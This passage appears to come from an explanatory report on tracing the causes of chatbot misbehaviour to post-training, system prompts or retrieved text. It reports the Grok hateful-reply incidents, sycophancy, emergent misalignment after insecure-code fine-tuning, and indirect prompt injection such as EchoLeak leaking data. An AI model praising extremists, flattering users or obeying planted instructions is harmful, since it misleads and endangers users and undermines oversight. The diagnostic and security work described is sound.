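OpenAI suspects that reused training data helped the habit spread. Its developers use some of a model's responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded tic can enter the next round of training as an ideal answer, with no record of the prompt that first encouraged it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further work turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

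OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. This was the same kind of patch, in the same place, as in the sycophancy case. The causal evidence is better than it was for GPT-4o because OpenAI inspected the reward and tested a prediction about the prompt. It still falls short of a controlled replay because OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained identically but without the Nerdy reward.

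### Narrow training, broad effects

Training can change behavior outside its target. A habit that spreads from one personality to all of them is a mild example. In 2025 Betley and colleagues produced a severe one, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

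*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in that experiment. One model was trained on the same requests with secure answers. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but with user messages that asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned. Because the second control used identical insecure code, Betley and colleagues reasoned that broad misalignment depended on whether the assistant's conduct implied bad intent.

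Researchers usually measure the effect by asking open questions and having another model grade the answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions, such as what the model would wish for if it had one wish. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers drop refusals, stray code and answers that score under 50 for coherence. With one answer per question, a single bad answer is 1.4% of the total, so the study counts a model as dangerous only if more than 6% of its answers are bad.

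Rates of misaligned answers vary widely with the model and training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate from 0 to 40.7%. Companies rarely train on bad examples alone, however, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model eight questions 100 times, first with no system prompt and then with one that requested the answer as a Python string, as a programmer might.

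| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Ordinary training examples had mostly hidden the behavior until the prompt resembled the bad ones. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. One of the original controls, insecure code written for teaching purposes, also produced some misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with similar teaching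 language, while the model trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the teaching data had almost no such effect (0.3%).

Fine-tuning on good examples afterwards reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt. The original model's rate was zero.

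Other researchers question how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment with narrow training, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse it. Much of that apparent reversal came from a difference in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on the grader, the cutoff and the questions, and can be the same for two models that misbehave in different ways. It instead measures how eight behaviors change from the base model and compares those changes with the ones produced by matched harmless training.

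These objections are reasons not to apply a rate from one experiment to a commercial product. The basic finding still holds, because several groups have changed models' behavior in unrelated areas by training them on a narrow task, and models given harmless training on the same requests did not show the change. An investigator therefore can't rule out post-training just because the misbehavior is unrelated to what the developer was trying to teach.

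### Onset at a release, persistence without the prompt

A misbehavior probably comes from post-training if it begins with a new model version and persists after the investigator removes the system prompt. The timing counts against pretraining when both versions share a base model, and the persistence counts against the system prompt. OpenAI says each of its updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o involved new post-training, so a change in character between updates is more likely to come from post-training than from pretraining. Mentions of goblins met both conditions, since they increased with new models and appeared without the Nerdy prompt.

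It is hard to date the onset of a misbehavior because a company may change its system prompt or wrapper on the day it releases a model, and may replace a model without changing the name. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Wu and colleagues report that on September 25, 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind the API name mimo-v2.6-pro with one less prone to repeating itself. Answers collected under that name before and after that date therefore come from different models.

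Removing the prompt can also mislead as a test of where misbehavior originates. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixed-data experiment, the misbehavior nearly disappeared without the coding prompt, although training had caused it and the prompt only triggered it. Giving the same prompt to a model without the suspect training reveals this. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so the coding prompt could not have been enough by itself.

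Someone who reads the system prompt closely may still not identify the cue that triggers a trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions with details of Hitler's life, under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. They also made the claim at substantial rates when a prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

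Removing an instruction from a prompt can also make a fault worse. If it does, the instruction was suppressing something that originates elsewhere, most likely in the weights. An investigator can test this in Codex, which stores its instructions on the user's computer. OpenAI published a command that deletes the lines about goblins before starting the program.

Outsiders often can't remove a system prompt without changing something else. An investigator who suspects that ChatGPT's system prompt causes a behavior can send the same question through OpenAI's API, but Willison describes the GPT-4o in ChatGPT as a custom model, so the switch may change the weights too. Testing a model in another company's product can also change more than the prompt, but it can still be informative. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports that people first noticed GPT-5.5's verbal tic when they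 ran it through OpenClaw, a separate tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. A tic that appears in two products with the same model is more likely to come from the model, although social media posts are weak evidence of how common it was.

Some misbehavior that persists without the system prompt can still originate outside the weights. For example, refusals to discuss a political subject would persist whether they came from post-training, as they do in DeepSeek's models, or from an output filter.

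### Hidden rewards and training data

Outsiders can sometimes show that post-training is the likely source of a fault, but they can rarely say what went wrong. Companies seldom publish their reward signals, the relative importance they give each one, or their fine-tuning examples. Downloadable model weights don't reveal these either, because many combinations of rewards could have produced the same behavior.

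In the goblin case, outsiders learned of the patch before the cause. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired reported the anti-goblin instruction on a Tuesday, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. The instruction also named raccoons and pigeons, which showed that OpenAI knew of a wider problem with creatures. Nothing in it pointed to a personality reward, and OpenAI had to compare scored responses from its own training runs to find that cause.

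Even OpenAI's published account of the sycophancy case omits the weights of the thumbs signal and the primary signal, as well as the scores each gave to flattering answers. The weights alone wouldn't show how much each signal contributed, because a reward that is easy to earn or has a large numerical range can dominate training even with a small weight.

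## System prompts and other hidden instructions

OpenAI used new system prompts to reduce GPT-4o's flattery and discourage Codex from mentioning goblins, without retraining either model. A new system prompt takes effect as soon as the wrapper starts sending it, and a mistaken or unauthorized instruction can reach every user just as quickly.

### Who writes the instructions

Several parties can write instructions for a single answer. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual arrangement with a developer who asks for a helpful assistant, a deployer who asks for healthy recipes, and a user who asks what to cook, in that order of priority. Some products also add the user's saved preferences.

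Each party usually sees only the instructions it wrote. If a deployer's product starts to show bias, the deployer can't tell whether its own instructions, the developer's, or an interaction between the two caused it.

Models differ in how well they learn to follow this order of priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models system prompts that conflicted with the user's message on matters such as formatting and word choice. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for others the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. A deployer's rule can therefore have no effect even when it is in the context and clearly worded. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that models train on fewer than five levels of priority, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more.

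System prompts are also long. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collected 407 of them from 62 companies, mostly texts that outsiders had extracted or reconstructed, and those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. A simple classifier assigned 58% of the words in the whole collection to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy, though it labeled only 35 of 48 sampled passages correctly. Most of the lines that could cause misbehavior are therefore probably routine operating instructions.

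### Why one line affects unrelated topics

The system prompt is included in every request, so any line in it can affect any answer. Suppose an airline adds this to its assistant's prompt: "Our refund period is now 90 days. Make sure customers know." A passenger who asks about pet carriers may then get an answer about refunds, because the person who wrote the line had refund questions in mind but didn't limit the instruction to them.

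Neumann and colleagues measured how a sentence about the user affects what a model writes about other people. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three companies. In one condition, the system prompt identified the user as a member of a group such as Christians and asked for answers true to that identity. In the other, the user's message stated the identity, and the system prompt only instructed the model to be a helpful assistant.

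Each model wrote 200 words about each of 50 groups, for each of 50 kinds of user. A classifier then scored the descriptions for negative sentiment. For a described group $j$, the measure of bias was

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to a user from group $i$. A large value means that the description depends heavily on who is asking. The table gives the average bias with the identity in the system prompt minus the average bias with it in the user's message.

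| | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.062 |
| Larger model | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest difference. It wrote that centrists help to perpetuate inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but neutrally described them as people who draw on ideas from both sides when the user's message gave that identity. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in scenarios such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, stating an identity explicitly in the system prompt moved the ranking further from the no-identity ranking than stating it in the user's message did.

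Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to position, but the wording differed too. Only the system prompt included an instruction to stay true to the user's identity, which may account for much of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a short instruction can change answers on many subjects, but it doesn't show the effect of moving the same words from one position to the other.

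Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests or answering directly. A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognizing them, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. To separate these, they used two measures from signal detection theory:

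$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

The threshold for refusing, $c$, averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing. If the models' ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, $d'$, stayed fixed at 2.4, close to the study's average, this drop in $c$ would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. All 13 models shifted toward refusal under the prompts that stressed it. A prompt's priority explained 29% of the variation in $c$ that the other factors left unexplained,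 but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$.

Three of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each. Another language model labeled the responses, and a human checker agreed with 72 of 105 labels. With those reservations, a product that suddenly refuses more requests of every kind may well have a new system prompt. If it has become much worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, a change of model is more likely, because $d'$, which measures that ability, varied far more between models than between prompts.

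### Grok and "white genocide," May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag @grok under a post to get a public reply. On May 14, 2025, these replies began to bring up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that this lasted a few hours and that one of the questions was about a baseball player's statistics. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) describes another about a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok would produce an apology and then bring up South Africa again.

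xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed code review, and Neowin (2025) reports that xAI didn't say who had made it. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

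Outsiders could check the replies themselves, and CNBC and Gizmodo each confirmed the pattern. Their reports are useful because X appears to have deleted many of the posts afterwards. The pattern also fits xAI's explanation. Changing the weights instead would have required training a model to raise this one subject everywhere, which is far more work than editing a line of text, even though a company could install and remove those weights within a day.

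No one can tell from the replies whether the system prompt was edited or code inserted the same instruction elsewhere in the context. The public had to rely on xAI's account of which it was, when the change was made, and whether it was authorized.

A day later, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt also instructed Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general, and that Grok applied this to the Holocaust. If so, the instruction affected a subject its writer may never have considered. But the evidence is poor, because the supposed wording came from Grok itself and xAI had not said whether the two incidents were connected.

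### The return of old instructions, July 2025

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to an "upstream code path" had brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours. xAI blamed three lines in particular:

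- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should grasp a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response."
- It should "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to match hateful posts earlier in the thread. This is plausible because the thread is part of the context. If the bot imitates the tone of an extremist post, its reply becomes part of the thread it must imitate next.

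xAI said it had identified the lines through ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time. If everything else stayed fixed, those were controlled replays, the best evidence anyone could have. But the statement as Engadget quotes it gives no test questions or counts, so outsiders could not judge how much each line contributed.

Published reporting allows a rough check of the timing. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. Pacific ends at 3 p.m. the next day, or 6 p.m. Eastern. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that around then Grok's account was calling its earlier posts an error, and that xAI paused its replies that evening.

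Another possible cause was a line that xAI had added to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The worst posts came only a few days later, but xAI blamed older lines, which fit the onset better if the times xAI gave are right. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also reports that the revised prompts still encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided there was good evidence for them. xAI evidently didn't think such a line was enough to cause the trouble.

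The same article reports that xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model. That claim is believable if it means that no change to the weights set off the incident, though outsiders could not verify this, but it is much weaker if it means that the weights played no part. The three lines call for bluntness, a matching tone and a human manner, and none mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from the posts in the context or from what the model had learned.

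Musk's explanation on July 9 was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a tendency that training normally shapes. If the instructions were deprecated, Grok had presumably run with them before. If it did not praise Hitler then, something else must have changed, such as the weights, the rest of the prompt or the posts it was answering.

The recovery doesn't settle the question either. Within days, xAI had removed the old code, reorganized the surrounding system, revised the prompts and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Any of these changes might have stopped the posts. A better test would put the disclosed lines and the same threads into several models, including Grok 3. If only Grok 3 praised Hitler, its weights would be part of the cause.

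### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Later that week, users noticed that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In one case described in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok 4 was asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. It did similar searches when asked about abortion and US immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

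This was the easiest of the three episodes to check from outside, because Grok displayed its searches and several people reproduced them. Grok's published system prompt had no instruction to run those searches. Its instruction for controversial subjects was to find sources representing all sides.

Willison, one of those who reproduced the behavior, thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his views to guide its answers. Changing "Who do you" to "Who should one" at the start of a question produced a longer answer with a range of sources, which supports this explanation.

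xAI later gave much the same explanation. It first added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the behavior it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By July 15, it had also added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. As with the goblins, the company changed the prompt to suppress a behavior that it attributed to the weights.

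The system prompt may still have contributed. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that opens by calling the model "Grok 4 built by xAI" and also tells it to trust its own knowledge and values. Neither line mentions Musk, but the first names xAI, and the model's weights could encode the fact that he owns it. An investigator could test this by removing that line and asking the same questions with the same search tool. If the searches stopped, the behavior would depend on both the prompt and the weights. Outsiders had to trust xAI that the prompt they could read was complete and that a fix to the model was coming.

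### Sudden changes and the API comparison

Three signs point to a fault in the system prompt. The behavior starts and stops abruptly, the same odd theme appears in answers to unrelated questions, and the product behaves differently from the bare API, which lets an investigator send questions without the product's instructions. The May episode clearly showed the first two signs. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views showed neither, because users found them soon after the model's launch and only on controversial subjects.

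If the product and the API use the same weights and only the product's behavior changes, new weights can't be the cause. But a "bare" API call may still include hidden instructions. Neumann and colleagues note that even researchers who can write the deployer's prompt can't access the developer's own base instructions.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found that a gap opened suddenly between Grok 4's answers on the web and through the API. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific argument for ethnonationalism from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave ratings from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, the mean was 71.0 and the ratings hardly varied. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. Between the two tests, Musk reposted a claim that xAI had updated Grok's system prompts,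 but xAI published no explanation, and Scarso and colleagues say they don't know the cause.

Their own data are also consistent with the website having switched models. Later that November, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave a rating of exactly 70 in all 20 API runs. If the website had begun sending questions to Grok 4 Fast, its ratings would have risen to about 70 and become steady without any new prompt. The gap is evidence that something changed between the user and the API's version of Grok 4, but a new prompt and a switch of models explain it about equally well.

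Gaps between a model's API and web answers also exist when nothing has obviously gone wrong. In the same study, GPT-4.1 gave a mean rating of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web. Claude Opus 4.1 declined to give a rating in all 15 web runs but returned 25 every time through the API. A long-standing gap is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but one that appears suddenly is stronger evidence, particularly if the new answers share a theme.

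The signature is also much less useful when a company changes its instructions and its model together. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, studied how chatbots treat users with different political identities and found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, whereas Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Either new training or new instructions could explain the change. Timoneda writes that companies disclose so little of the process that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behavior.

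### Published and recovered prompts

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. IT-Online quotes xAI's promise that the public could review "every prompt change". Within two months, xAI blamed another incident on a line about offending politically correct people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that this line is absent from the history of the published prompts. He notes that xAI updated the repository by hand and recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

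The line's absence fits xAI's account that old instructions returned through other code. It also meant that nobody outside the company could confirm that the line had run.

Automatic publication would fix delays and omissions, but the published file would still not be the text the model receives. GitHub lists the language of xAI's prompt repository as Jinja, a templating language. Each time a request arrives, code fills in the template's blanks and can include or omit whole passages. A company could publish an accurate template while other code added instructions before or after it. Only a record of the final text sent to the model can show which instructions it received for a particular answer.

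A published prompt still gives outsiders wording to test in a controlled replay, and a dated history lets them check whether an edit came before a change in behavior. But prompts change so often that some edit will precede almost any incident. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several rapid changes to the prompt for X's "Ask Grok" feature in a single week, and Patsakis and colleagues found that some companies' prompts gained or lost thousands of words between releases.

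Behavior can also change when the prompt supposedly hasn't. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. The Decoder reported that in tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or some control over the output. Different search results or an undisclosed instruction could have had the same effect.

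Outsiders sometimes recover hidden instructions from a product, but the accuracy of these texts is uncertain. Patsakis and colleagues compared five system prompts that Anthropic had published for its Claude models with recovered versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the recovered ones 20,215. For four of the models, 76% to 94% of the published text's five-word sequences appeared in the recovered version, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 38%.

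A high match suggests that the part Anthropic had already published was recovered accurately. It is weak evidence for the other 17,000 or so words, mostly instructions for tools, since anyone could combine a genuine public text with invented additions. The low match for Sonnet 4.6 might mean that the recovery was faulty or that the two texts date from different times. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify the recovered texts, and a chatbot can reproduce the wrong prompt by mistake. Willison raises this possibility for Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4. What appeared to be its system prompt may have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which it had found by searching the web.

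## Retrieved text and tool outputs

Retrieved text and tool outputs change with every question, unlike the system prompt, which is much the same for every user. A fault in them therefore tends to affect one subject or kind of request. It can also appear or vanish when somebody edits a web page, even if the developer and the deployer change nothing.

### How retrieval picks passages

Retrieval begins before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

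$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ is a passage's. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The wrapper then inserts the few highest-ranked passages into the context.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, used this method to build a test set. They cut documents into 500-token passages that overlapped by 50 tokens, retrieved the ten most similar, had GPT-4o score them for relevance, and kept three. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simpler version. They ranked passages of about 100 tokens by the words each shared with the question and kept five.

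Each of these choices can cause a bad answer. Cutting a document in the wrong place can separate "90 days" from the heading that limits it to vouchers. If the software keeps only three passages, it drops the fourth even when that is the only one with the answer. It also returns its full quota of passages when nothing in the index is relevant, because some passages always rank highest.

### Missing, misranked, false and misread documents

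In the refund case, the right page might be missing because nobody indexed it or because it ranked too low. The model then has to answer from its weights, which are often out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In July 2026, all ten models were more accurate with web search on, scoring 84% to 95%. Of the 571 wrong answers from runs without search, 153 could be classified. Of those 153, 66% gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value found in no rule. An outdated answer is therefore weak evidence that a product retrieved an outdated page, since the weights often produce the same error.

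A wrong document can also rank high. In an incident that Paul and Nandy collected from an unnamed company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, but the product kept encoding questions with the old one. Two embedding models arrange meanings differently, so similarity scores between their vectors aren't meaningful. Nothing crashed, because both models produce vectors of the same length by default. Mean similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the software still returned its usual number of passages. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

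Anyone who looked at the similarity scores would have seen this fault on the first day. In a test system, Paul and Nandy added a check that the mean similarity of the retrieved documents was above 0.62. A mean of 0.41 would have failed it. Another product would need its own threshold, because typical scores vary between embedding models.

Sometimes retrieval finds a relevant source, but the source is false. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which places a generated answer above the search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in reply to a question about cheese that wouldn't stick. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a joke comment on Reddit that was in the model's context. The comment was on the right subject, but one could also blame the model for missing the joke, so it isn't always clear whether the source was false or the model misread it.

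A model can also misread a good source. If a page gives a 30-day limit for tickets and a 90-day limit for vouchers, the model may apply the 90-day limit to tickets. Irrelevant passages make such errors more likely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tested models on questions that require information from two passages. The models answered substantially better when given only those two passages than when several irrelevant ones were included.

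A company can usually tell these faults apart by reading the text that was inserted into the context, if it kept a copy. If the right passage is missing, the fault is in the indexing or ranking. If the passage is there but wrong, the fault is in the source. If it is there and correct, the model probably misread it.

### Errors from tools

Suppose the airline's assistant gets its fares and rules from a database. The model can repeat the database's output faithfully and still give a passenger wrong information. If the database returns a copy stored last night, the assistant may quote a fare that no longer exists. If the database's owner starts giving the refund period in hours instead of days, the assistant may tell a passenger that the period is 720 days. If the database fails but returns an empty list instead of an error message, the assistant may say there are no flights.

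Ordinary monitoring misses many such faults because a web service can report success while returning bad content. In 22% of the incidents Paul and Nandy studied, an output passed format checks but had the wrong meaning.

A changed or broken format can also lead to a bad action instead of a bad answer. In one incident, a tool returned a malformed reply, and the product's code kept retrying all weekend, at a cost of $2,400, because nobody had listed that error as a reason to stop.

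In their test system, Paul and Nandy found that declaring the expected type of every value and checking it at each handover eliminated 92% of failures at the boundaries between components. Checks on meaning, such as whether a number falls in a plausible range, caught 81% of errors in correctly formatted values. A range check would stop the 720-day refund period but not last night's fare, which is still within the plausible range.

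The best evidence of a tool fault is the tool's raw reply in the product's log. If the reply contains "720" without a unit, the tool or the code that calls it is at fault. If it contains "720 hours", the model misread the reply.

### Instructions planted in pages and emails

Retrieved text can contain instructions as well as facts. An attacker can put instructions for AI assistants on a web page or in an email that a product may later retrieve. The model may obey them, because only training makes a model put the operator's instructions first. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack can lead to a false answer or, if the model can use tools, an unauthorized action.

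In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's emails and files. An email from a stranger could make Copilot leak internal data when the worker later asked it a question, even if the worker never clicked on anything in the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

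A planted instruction affects only the conversations in which the product retrieves the page or email that contains it. The instruction may be easy to spot, but users seldom read a retrieved article in full, and a context may contain hundreds of passages.

### Attribution by removal

An investigator can find the passages that affected an answer by deleting some of them and measuring what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by deleting passages or sentences at random. They keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable the model makes it after each deletion. They then fit a linear model:

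$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original answer, and $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is in the context and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's estimated effect, and $b$ is the estimate with no passages. The left side, called the logit, is almost the same as the log-probability when $p$ is small, but unlike the log-probability it has no upper limit, which suits a linear model better.

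In the refund case, suppose the wrapper inserted four passages: the current policy (30 days), the 2019 policy (90 days), a page about pets and a page about baggage. The assistant answered "90 days". The investigator then tries eight combinations of passages, with these invented results:

| Passages kept | Probability of "90 days" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| Current policy, baggage | 0.02 | −3.9 |
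| 2019 policy, baggage | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Current policy, 2019 policy | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Pets, baggage | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| Current policy, pets | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| 2019 policy, pets | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| All four | 0.70 | 0.8 |

These combinations are balanced, with each passage in four runs and each pair together in two. The best-fitting weight for a passage is therefore the average logit when it is included minus the average when it is left out. For the 2019 policy, that is 1.9 − (−3.0), or 4.9. The weight is −1.9 for the current policy and −0.1 for each of the pages about pets and baggage. So the 2019 policy was responsible for the wrong answer, and the current policy made that answer less likely, but not by enough to prevent it.

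Random combinations are rarely this balanced, so ContextCite finds the weights by regression. Because usually only a few passages matter, it uses a form that sets small weights to zero. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, it needed only 32 random deletions to fit the weights for a context of 98 sentences.

Deleting one passage at a time is simpler, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can fail when two passages support the same answer. If a travel blog also gives 90 days, for example, the answer might have a probability of 0.95 with both pages, 0.93 with only one and 0.10 with neither. Deleting one page lowers the probability by only 0.02, so neither page appears responsible for the answer. Random deletion sometimes removes both pages, and if every combination appears equally often, the fit gives each page a weight of about 2.6.

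Attribution by removal is good at finding planted text. In tests with two types of planted instruction, ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues found 89% of the malicious texts that one attack inserted into a question-answering dataset.

For ordinary text, researchers usually measure accuracy by making new random deletions and comparing the predicted effects with the actual ones. Trinh and colleagues did this for three open models on three datasets. They reported the rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the effects in exactly the right order. It was 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite, 0.75 to 0.94 for AttriBoT, a faster version of deleting one passage at a time, and 0.64 to 0.82 for TracLLM, the newer method by Wang and colleagues.

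This rank correlation measure favors ContextCite, which fits its weights to the same kind of deletion the measure uses. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, and TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't prove that a method finds the passages that matter most.

The methods also differ in speed. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM takes hundreds of seconds to trace one answer. AT2, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead uses the model's attention weights, which describe how much each token draws on earlier ones. After a long initial training, AT2 takes less time than running the model once on the text and is about as accurate as methods that make many deletions. But an investigator can't get attention weights from a closed model.

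ContextCite needs token probabilities, as *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes, and many commercial APIs don't report them. Without them, an investigator can paste different combinations of passages into the prompt, ask the question many times with each, and count how often the answer recurs, but this is slower and less precise.

### Search off, then the same text pasted in

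Even without probabilities, an investigator can test whether retrieved text caused an error by turning search off and then pasting the same text into her message. If the error disappears with search off, the weights and the rest of the context probably don't produce it by themselves. If it returns when she pastes the text, the text is enough to cause it, without the index or the search tool. She still has to read the text to tell whether the source was false or the model misread it.

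Turning search off and pasting in the retrieved text both change slightly more than the text itself. Turning search off may also remove instructions about how to search, or make the wrapper switch to another model. Pasted text arrives in the user's message, which many models give more authority than tool output, so a planted instruction may work better when pasted than it did in the tool output. Pasting in a second version with the error corrected is a useful control, because the two pasted versions differ only in the error.

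When a missing document causes the error, the opposite happens. The error persists with search off, because the model was already answering from its weights, and it disappears when the investigator pastes in the right page.

The signature can also fail if the document was in the pretraining text. A model that learned the 2019 policy may answer "90 days" with search on or off, even if the product retrieved the old page. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that answers from memory and from the document look identical in this case.

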